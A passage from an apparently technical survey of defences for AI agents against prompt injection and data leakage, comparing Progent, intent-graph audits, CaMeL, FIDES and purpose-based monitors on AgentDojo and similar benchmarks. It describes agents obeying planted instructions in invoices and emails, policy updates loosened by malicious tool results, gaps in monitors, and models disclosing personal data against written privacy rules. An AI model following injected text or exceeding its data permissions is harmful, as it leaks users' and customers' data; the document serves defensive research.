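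When a person reviewed every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would reject any malicious address, so the result largely follows from that assumption. Progent also doesn't try to stop attacks that use only permitted calls, such as planted text that leads the assistant to buy one shop's toner instead of another's. Qu and colleagues add that Progent's guarantees about data cover only the restrictions written into its policy.

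### An audit based on an intent graph

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measures how much legitimate work each kind of restriction prevents. A language model reads the request and the tool catalogue once per task, which takes a median of 3.6 seconds, and writes an intent graph. The graph divides the task into steps and lists the tools each step may use. It can also limit a tool's arguments and require one step to come before another.

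Ordinary code then checks each call against the graph, taking a median of 5.7 microseconds. It blocks a call if the tool isn't in the graph or the call comes too early, and flags a call for review if its arguments break a limit. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is attending an event and what their email addresses are. The graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an attacker, and the code blocks that email because sending email isn't in the graph.

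Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of a GPT-4o model from May 2024 and noted which calls the audit would have stopped. The table covers 76 tasks that he did not use to design the audit. An attack counts as successful if it worked in the original run and the audit would have missed its first harmful call. The count of flagged tasks includes the blocked ones.

| Restrictions | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks flagged | Legitimate tasks blocked |
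|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, with lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The full audit missed 3.3% of attacks under a stricter count, which requires it to catch an attack's first malicious call even if that call is harmless.

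Listing the permitted tools gives most of the protection. Requiring the agent to call them in a set order stops a few more attacks but nearly doubles the number of blocked tasks, because agents often have good reasons to use a different order. Exempting lookups of the user's own mail, files and other data from the audit is a much better tradeoff. An attacker can then make the assistant open the customer file, but the audit still checks the email that would send it. Web page fetches can't be exempted, because the requested address can carry data out.

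A second model, GPT-5.2 in the tests, decides whether each flagged call is necessary. It receives the request, the graph, the earlier calls and the flagged call, but no tool outputs, so it never reads the invoices. It can also run small checks in code, such as testing whether a recipient's address appears in the request.

With lookups exempt, this reviewer cleared 22% of the flagged legitimate calls when the audit enforced an order and 25% when it didn't. It cleared none of the 242 and 226 flagged harmful calls in those two versions. Without the order requirement, this reduced the share of legitimate tasks with a flag from 27.6% to 21.1%. (The starting figure differs from the table because Shavit tested the reviewer on only one of the three sets of graphs he had generated.)

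The reviewer's record on harmful calls is impressive, but the attacks were not designed to fool it. The 25% comes from only seven cleared calls out of 28. Like auto mode's judge, the reviewer also can't confirm facts that appear only in a tool's output, such as the name of a new supplier on an invoice.

Suppose 1,000 tasks include 10 in which an attacker has planted an instruction. At the rates in the table, checking tools and arguments but exempting lookups would prevent about four successful attacks. It would also flag about 250 of the 990 legitimate tasks and block 87 of those. That may be acceptable for a payments assistant, but most people would turn the check off on an assistant that handles routine mail.

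### A simpler tool filter, and the limits of replaying runs

A much simpler defence did nearly as well. AgentDojo's tool filter has a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts, then removes the others. Shavit recalculated the filter's results from AgentDojo's published runs. On the same 76 tasks, 6.5% of attacks succeeded with the filter. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it.

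In their own tests, Shi and colleagues found the filter less effective than Progent in both security and completed tasks. They say this is because the filter can only keep or remove a whole tool. If the manager's request involves email, the assistant can still send any file to any address.

The tool filter's agent ran with the filter in place, whereas Shavit's audit only judged recordings. Replaying recordings overstates the audit's security, because a real agent might find another route after the audit blocks a call. It also makes the audit look more disruptive than it may be, because the agent might finish the task another way. Shavit therefore doesn't claim that the audit works better than the filter.

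He also tried a live test with GPT-5.2, but even with no defence the agent ignored the planted instructions in all 20 runs, so the audit had nothing to prevent. The replay results show protection for an older agent that followed such instructions much more often.

### Measuring the privilege that a defence leaves open

*Ajar* had the same problem. AgentDojo's standard attack didn't work on its undefended agent, so a defence that allowed every call would have had a perfect attack success rate of zero. Even when some attacks succeed, the rate covers only calls that the agent proposes, so a policy might still permit a harmful transfer that a different attack or agent would produce.

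*Ajar* therefore tests the defence on calls that the agent never made. At each point in a task, it generates both needed and unneeded calls and records which the defence would allow. Each unneeded call has a weight *w* for the harm it could do.

| Unneeded call | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | 1 |
| Reversible, affects someone else | 3 |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | 9 |
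| Irreversible, affects someone else or moves money | 27 |

The measure, called over-privilege leakage, is

*L* = (total *w* of the unneeded calls allowed) / (total *w* of all unneeded calls offered)

Suppose that while the assistant enters invoices, *Ajar* offers it three calls it doesn't need: reading the customer file (1), permanently deleting an old invoice (9) and emailing the customer file to the accountant (27). A defence that allows only the reading has a leakage of 1/37, or about 3%, compared with 27/37, or about 73%, for one that allows only the email. If the assistant ignores the planted line, both defences have an attack success rate of zero.

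A defence could reach zero leakage by refusing every call, so *Ajar* also measures the share of required calls that the defence allows. A separate measure covers calls that the task permits but doesn't need at that point. *Ajar* tests five defences on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, including auto mode, CaMeL, Permission Assistant and AC4A. Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would permit each call, while AC4A writes one policy per task and never changes it. Claude Sonnet 5 makes the decisions or writes the policies for all five defences.

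| Defence | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Permitted calls refused | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 5.4% | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 32.3% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 13.3% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 29.4% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 1.3 to 2.5% | 92.4%, 89.0% |

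(The refusals of permitted calls are for the 316 calls that *Ajar* could test on all five defences.)

For comparison, a policy that lists the tools each task needs but doesn't limit their arguments has a leakage of 35.5%. Allowing only the exact arguments in AgentDojo's own solutions reduces leakage to 0.2%. Much tighter policies are therefore possible, but only for someone who already knows the solution.

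Progent and AC4A differ by less than one point in leakage but by 37 points in completed tasks. A defence can therefore keep leakage low without blocking legitimate work, and one that disrupts a lot of work doesn't necessarily leak less.

*Ajar* also counted the AgentDojo attacks for which a defence would allow every call the attacker needs. Progent would allow 34 of 609, or 5.6%, although only 1.0% of attacks succeeded in its own tests. The two figures come from different models, so the gap isn't exact, but one would expect the first to be higher because an attack succeeds only if the agent also follows the attacker's instructions.

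Auto mode's leakage is high partly because it is designed to stop dangerous actions rather than unnecessary ones. But its design doesn't explain all of the leakage, which fell only to 27.9% when the researchers tripled the weight of the most harmful calls. Auto mode would also have allowed 74 of the 581 attacks it could be tested on.

The ranking of the other four is much less certain, because their confidence intervals overlap. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of the labels for needed and unneeded calls, and the rest depend on *Ajar*'s rules. Those rules count a call as unneeded if it reaches the goal with a tool that AgentDojo's solution doesn't use, so a defence can score lower for allowing a valid alternative.

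### When the steps emerge on the way

Some requests don't contain enough information to write a tight policy. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment accordingly. The existing payment is 1,100 and the notice raises the rent by 100, so the correct amount is 1,200, but the request contains none of these figures. In *Ajar*'s tests, Progent allowed the agent to change the payment to 1,200, but also to 0.01. CaMeL refused even the correct amount. Permission Assistant allowed 1,200 and refused the wrong amounts, although its model wasn't given the notice. It presumably refused them because they were implausible, which wouldn't help much against a false notice that set the rent at 1,250.

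Sometimes the request doesn't specify the actions. If the manager types "do what my Monday to-do email asks", a policy based only on her words can let the assistant find and read that email, but not carry out the tasks in it. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation of Conseca. A broader initial policy would let the assistant finish the tasks, but it would also give an attacker more permitted actions to exploit.

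Progent can revise its policy after the agent reads the email. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a to-do email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack. Progent proposes allowing the tools this requires, and the approver agrees. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which could lead Progent to propose allowing the agent to send email as well. The approver has to accept the first proposal and reject the second, though both come from text the agent read during the task.

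Revising the policy therefore gives up the main advantage of writing it early, that outside text couldn't expand it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an update based on a malicious tool result may loosen Progent's restrictions. The solver can detect that an update adds permissions, but it can't determine whether the manager would want them. The to-do task fails if the approver rejects every addition, but if it accepts them all, Progent no longer guarantees that an attacker can't expand the agent's permissions.

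A person who reads the question can do better than either setting. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so she would see far fewer prompts than if she had to approve every call. But many AgentDojo tasks state their goals clearly, and an assistant that works from to-do emails would probably ask more often. Testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands, which is a reason to keep these questions rare and specific. The manager is much more likely to notice a problem if she is asked "Send customers_q3.xlsx to accountant@ledger.example?" than if she is asked "Allow email?"

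The policy can avoid some of these questions by specifying where a missing value must come from. *ToolFence* (2026) divides a call's arguments into values fixed by the request or another trusted record, values that must come from a particular field of an earlier tool result, and values the agent may choose. The manager's policy could require the accountant's address to come from the address-book lookup, even if nobody knew the address when the task began. The software must track the origin of each value to enforce that rule.

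## Limiting data by purpose, destination and origin

A policy can permit the assistant to email the accountant without restricting what the email contains. The assistant can then send the wrong data to a permitted address through a permitted call, as happened with the credentials in Qu and colleagues' debugging report. Information-flow control limits the data as well as the call. Software labels each piece of data when the agent reads it, carries the label through every later step, and checks the label before any data leaves.

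### How labels combine

A label usually has two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may receive the data, and the integrity part records whether it came from a trusted source. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper, set out how to label something that an agent makes from two pieces of data, *x* and *y*:

readers(*x* ⊔ *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

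origin(*x* ⊔ *y*) = untrusted if either *x* or *y* is untrusted

The symbol ⊔ stands for joining two labels. Only people who may receive both sources may receive the result.

Suppose the finance manager's company lets its accountant have quarterly totals but not customers' addresses, and the file store labels each sheet of the workbook separately.

| Data | Who may receive it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
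| The manager's message | Anyone | Trusted |
| Totals sheet | Finance team, accountant | Trusted |
| Customer sheet, with addresses | Finance team | Trusted |
| Invoice from outside | Finance team, accountant | Untrusted |

Before an email goes out, the software checks that every recipient is on the list of those allowed to receive its contents, and that only trusted text led the agent to send it.

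| Email to the accountant | Who may receive the contents | What the agent had read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | Finance team, accountant | Trusted text | Goes out |
| Whole workbook | Finance team | Trusted text | Blocked |
| "The ferry operator is three months behind" | Finance team | Trusted text | Blocked |
| Totals, after opening an outside invoice | Finance team, accountant | Trusted and untrusted text | Blocked |

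The sentence about the ferry operator got past the DLP scanner because it shared no text with the customer file. Here the label is based on what the model had read, so rewording the sentence doesn't remove the label.

These labels would also stop the forbidden request, even though the manager asked for the file herself. They would not affect the totals-only email in its original form, because the company had no rule in that case against the accountant receiving customer records. The accountant would be on the list for both sheets, so the workbook would go out just as it does for the plain request.

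### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values such as a name or an amount. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each value with its sources and permitted readers.

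For "Send our accountant the Q3 totals", the program might be:

```python
sheet   = read_sheet("customers_q3.xlsx", "Totals")
contact = find_contact("accountant")
totals  = ask_quarantined_model("Copy out the totals", sheet)
send_email(to=contact.email, body=totals)
```

Before the last line runs, a policy receives the call, its arguments and their labels. The policy is a small Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

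If an attacker had planted text in the totals sheet, the quarantined model might return a wrong number, which the accountant would receive. But the text couldn't add an attachment or a second email, because the program would already be written. In the planted-line history, the program for "enter this week's invoices" wouldn't contain an email. CaMeL's guarantee covers which calls the agent makes and where labelled data goes, but not whether the values are right. Qu and colleagues point out that it also assumes the tools work as described.

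CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long plan can run almost to the end before a step fails. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore translate the plan into a finite-state model and check that model before any tool runs. For instance, a company could require approval before every email with customer data. If some path through the plan skips the approval, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model can repair the plan. Checks that depend on actual values, such as who may receive a particular sheet, can still run only when the call is made.

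It is unclear how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports an AgentDojo run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw's own agent completed 59. In *Ajar*'s tests, the agent completed nearly two-thirds of its tasks with CaMeL. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, which may have lowered its score, and the choice of model probably matters a great deal too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to multi-agent systems, argues that the reduction should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

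CaMeL also took significantly longer than defences based on prompts or filters in *ToolFence*'s comparison, because the programs it generates are usually longer than ordinary tool calls.

### FIDES hides data from the planner

CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. Costa and colleagues' FIDES keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one call at a time.

In a simple version of that loop, the conversation has a single label. As soon as the assistant opens an outside invoice, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the software refuses any later email, even one the manager asked for. When a tool result would make the conversation's label stricter, FIDES postpones the change by storing the result in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading the contents, which keep their own label.

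Sometimes the model needs information from the variable. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create the event if it finds one. A quarantined model reads the emails and can answer only yes or no. Whoever wrote the emails can influence that answer but can't fit an instruction into one bit. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can allow a yes or no from untrusted text while blocking free text.

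Costa and colleagues show that checking labels in this way can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two states of the company's data that differ only in secrets, let *g* be the effect of a particular series of tool calls, and let ≈ mean that an outsider can't tell two states apart. Then

if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

The outsider may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. If the assistant emails "please ring me" to the accountant only when a customer has fallen behind on payments, the email contains no customer data, but the accountant can work out that a customer is behind. A property that ruled this out would mean banning nearly every outgoing call once the agent had read something secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

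They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple loop and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either, after they excluded cases that AgentDojo misjudged or that the policies deliberately allowed. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column is the unweighted average of the four applications.

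| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Simple loop, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a simple agent under the same checks. Its completion rate is about 34 points lower than an unprotected agent's. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the simple agent grew to 16%. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably handle the variables better. But it wouldn't recover all the lost tasks, because FIDES blocks some of them by design. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

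The absence of successful attacks also depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every place where an attack could appear. No company has a list of all such places. A company could instead treat everything from outside as untrusted, but that would block more work.

### When everything inherits the label

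Suppose the assistant opens the whole workbook, and the model then writes a single figure for the quarter's revenue. The accountant is allowed to receive that figure. But a language model draws on everything in its context, and the software can't observe which cells the figure came from. The safe choice is to give the figure the combined labels of everything the model read. That includes the label on the customers' addresses, so the check blocks the figure. After enough steps like this, nearly everything has the strictest label in the company. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, and other researchers call it label creep.

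*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 140 scenarios in which no tracked data reached the agent's later action, and FIDES still flagged 94 of them (67%). It also missed 23 of 40 scenarios in which the data indirectly affected the agent's course of action, a gap much like the one explicit secrecy leaves. NeuroTaint, the tracker the paper proposes, flagged one of the 140 and missed three of the 40. All of these measurements come from NeuroTaint's own developers.

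Finer labels help. If the totals sheet has its own label and the assistant opens only that sheet, the figure never picks up the stricter label. This works for spreadsheets and databases, but much less well for a long email that mixes the totals with customers' details.

Software can also estimate which inputs a call used and drop the labels of the others. On AgentDojo, with an agent built on Qwen3-8B, *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the surplus labels, compared with 38.3% for the next best method. It missed a real flow of data in 3.9% of episodes, though none of these misses let an attack past the integrity check. Because the labels can miss real flows, the company loses the guarantee that made information-flow control attractive.

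The remaining option is declassification, which uses a rule to deliberately relax a label. For example, the company might let the accountant receive any total that covers at least 20 customers. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless someone devises declassification rules that software can apply safely.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that leaves part of the decision to a second model. FlowSeal labels records by owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares data. Where necessary, the second model compares the protected records with the proposed output. It receives none of the agent's conversation, so nobody can use the conversation to persuade it. Across the tests, between 0 and 3.3% of protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of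 harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best prompt-based defence. But Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection, so their results don't cover the planted line.

### Data the agent may see but not use

A list of permitted readers doesn't record the purposes for which they may receive the data. The accountant may need customers' addresses to trace invoices but not to check revenue. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models respect this kind of limit when a written policy requires it.

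Each test session gave a model an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to prepare a tool call for a product offer. The model could read all four details, but the researchers' rules prohibited sending them for this task. The call had fields where the details would fit, and in most sessions a memo also claimed that the form required them. The pressure to disclose had six levels, from empty fields with no memo to a memo in which a compliance lead overrode the policy. Each of five models was tested at every level with four versions of the privacy policy, which made 24 sessions per model and 120 in all. A session counted as a disclosure if the call contained any of the four details.

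| Policy in the prompt | Disclosures in 30 sessions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 66.7% | 48.8–80.8% |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 | 60.0% | 42.3–75.4% |
| Don't send these four details unless authorised | 14 | 46.7% | 30.2–63.9% |
| Also ties permission to purpose and destination, and ranks above any memo | 8 | 26.7% | 14.2–44.4% |

The models in the first row had no rule to follow, so their disclosures were not disobedience. In the other 90 sessions, the models had a rule and broke it in 40 of them. When a model disclosed anything, it usually disclosed most of the profile, averaging 3.25 of the four details.

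Disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's rate is low partly because ten of its 24 responses contained no readable call and were counted as sessions without a disclosure. Five of the 14 readable responses, or 36%, contained a disclosure. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing in 12 sessions, while the three Claude models disclosed something in eight of 18. A careful written rule can therefore prevent every disclosure in tests of one model and fail often with another.

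Reading the models' prose wouldn't have caught all of this. In the 26 sessions where the DeepSeek models made disclosures, the accompanying text never used the language of making an exception.

A model can also use a detail without copying it, for example by offering a more expensive product to someone with a high income. To look for this, Dong and colleagues ran a counterfactual test on the two DeepSeek models. They set the income to $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000, kept everything else fixed and prohibited any use of the income. The product tier, where an effect should have appeared, was "standard" in all 60 calls. The calls differed in 58 of 60 pairs with different incomes, but they also differed in all 120 pairs with the same income, mostly in wording, so these differences were not evidence that income mattered. When the policy allowed income to determine the tier, the models chose the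 right tier in all 30 calls, so the test could detect an effect.

The study is small and artificial. It used one invented task, tried each combination of model, pressure and policy once, and captured the calls on a local machine, so no data went to an outside service. Its rates apply only to the prompts it tested, so they don't estimate how often agents disclose data at work. The differences between models are too uncertain to rank their makers. The study does establish that an explicit privacy rule in a prompt can fail.

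### A monitor for purpose, destination and field

Dong and colleagues propose to enforce the rule outside the model. Their monitor sits between the model and its tools, and for each protected value in a call it looks up

allow(*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*)

where *d* is the value, *s* its source, *p* the purpose of the task, *r* the destination and *f* the field of the call. The manager's company might set these rules:

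| Data | Purpose | Destination | Field | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 totals | Revenue check | Accountant | Body | Permit |
| Customer address | Revenue check | Accountant | Attachment | Block |
| Customer address | Invoice tracing | Accountant | Attachment | Permit |
| Customer address | Invoice tracing | Accountant | Subject line | Block |
| Customer address | Invoice tracing | Marketing agency | Attachment | Block |

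When the purpose is a revenue check, the monitor can now distinguish the totals-only email from the plain request. It takes the purpose from the active task and the destination from the tool's registration, and ignores claims about either in the model's output or retrieved documents. A memo from the accountant's hijacked mailbox saying that the audit requires addresses would therefore not change the decision. The monitor can block a call, remove or transform a value, or ask for confirmation. A confirmation covers only the exact call that the person approved.

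The monitor recognises exact copies of protected values and derived values that somebody has registered in advance. If the company has registered that an income of $175,000 becomes "premium", the monitor can stop "premium" from entering a marketing call that isn't permitted to use income. It would miss the sentence about the ferry operator, since nobody could have registered that. FIDES would stop the sentence because it labels whatever the model writes after reading the file, but it would often stop harmless sentences for the same reason.

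The monitor has had little testing so far. When Dong and colleagues replayed calls from 12 of their sessions, it blocked all 12 calls that copied the profile. In a second check, it blocked nine prohibited calls that contained the person's occupation and let through three authorised ones. These results confirm that the code follows its rules when the labels are complete, but three authorised calls are too few to give a useful false-positive rate. The paper lists a comparison with exact-value DLP, human confirmation and other defences, but gives no results for it.

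### Giving the agent less to begin with

The assistant can't send an address it never received. Privacy law calls this principle data minimisation, and AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues published in 2024, was an early system built on it. According to Dong and colleagues, it restricted the agent to the information its task needed, so that outside applications couldn't coax it into revealing irrelevant private data. For the Q3 totals, that would mean giving the assistant one sheet of the workbook. This restriction can't help if the agent needs a detail for one step and must keep it out of the next.

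Many tools make minimisation difficult because they return far more than the agent asked for. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, published in March, describe a user who asked an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor. The file-reading tool returned the whole record, and the agent sent the auditor the credit card number and security code as well. They define the data that an agent over-exposes as

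over-exposed = (sent \ (needed ∪ intended)) ∩ retrieved

where the backslash means "except for". In the totals-only history, the assistant retrieved and sent the totals and the customer records, while the manager intended only the totals and the accountant needed nothing more. The formula leaves the customer records, which is exactly what went wrong.

AgentRaft is a program for testing agents before release. It works out which tools can pass data to one another, writes requests that trigger those chains of calls, and tracks the data that comes out at the end. In an environment derived from 6,675 real tools, it found over-exposure in 57.07% of the possible chains, and 65.42% of the data fields that agents transmitted were over-exposed. The test was designed to find leaks and counted chains and fields rather than requests, so these figures don't show how often office requests cause a leak.

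AgentRaft writes the user requests itself, so the imaginary user's intent is known in advance. It determines which data the task needed by a vote among several language models guided by privacy laws. A deployed monitor that applied the formula to the manager's message would have to infer both the manager's intent and the data the task needed, so it would have the same difficulties as the alignment judge.

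Chrome limits its agent by website, using a system Parker describes called Agent Origin Sets. Here "origin" means roughly a site's address, not the source of a piece of data. For each task, a gating function that receives no untrusted web content decides which relevant sites the agent may only read and which it may also click and type on. The browser can keep content from all other sites away from the agent, including adverts embedded in a page it is reading. A web address generated by the model could contain private data, so Chrome lets the agent open one only if it is a known public address.

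If the assistant worked in Chrome, the accountant's portal might be writable and the marketing agency's site neither readable nor writable. A planted line then couldn't make the assistant send the customer file to the agency's site, but it could still make the assistant send it to the portal, because the sets limit where data can go but not which data can go there. The first version Chrome shipped tracked only the read-writable set.

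### What this takes from DLP and what it adds

Before sensitive data leaves, these controls, like DLP, check whether its recipient is allowed to receive it. A company that already labels its files could reuse those labels and turn its rules about recipients into lists of permitted readers.

Information-flow control also records what the agent had read before it wrote the email and whether untrusted text could have influenced the call. That evidence would identify the planted-line cases among the 1,000 emails, but the totals-only cases would still look legitimate until the check includes a purpose.

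Byun and Li's database took the purpose from whoever made the query, but an agent's monitor shouldn't take it from the agent. The manager could choose "revenue check" from a list, or a developer could tie the purpose to a fixed workflow. A model could also infer the purpose from "Send our accountant the Q3 totals", so the manager wouldn't have to choose it. But if the model wrongly infers "invoice tracing", the later checks will let the customers' addresses go out even though they work as designed.
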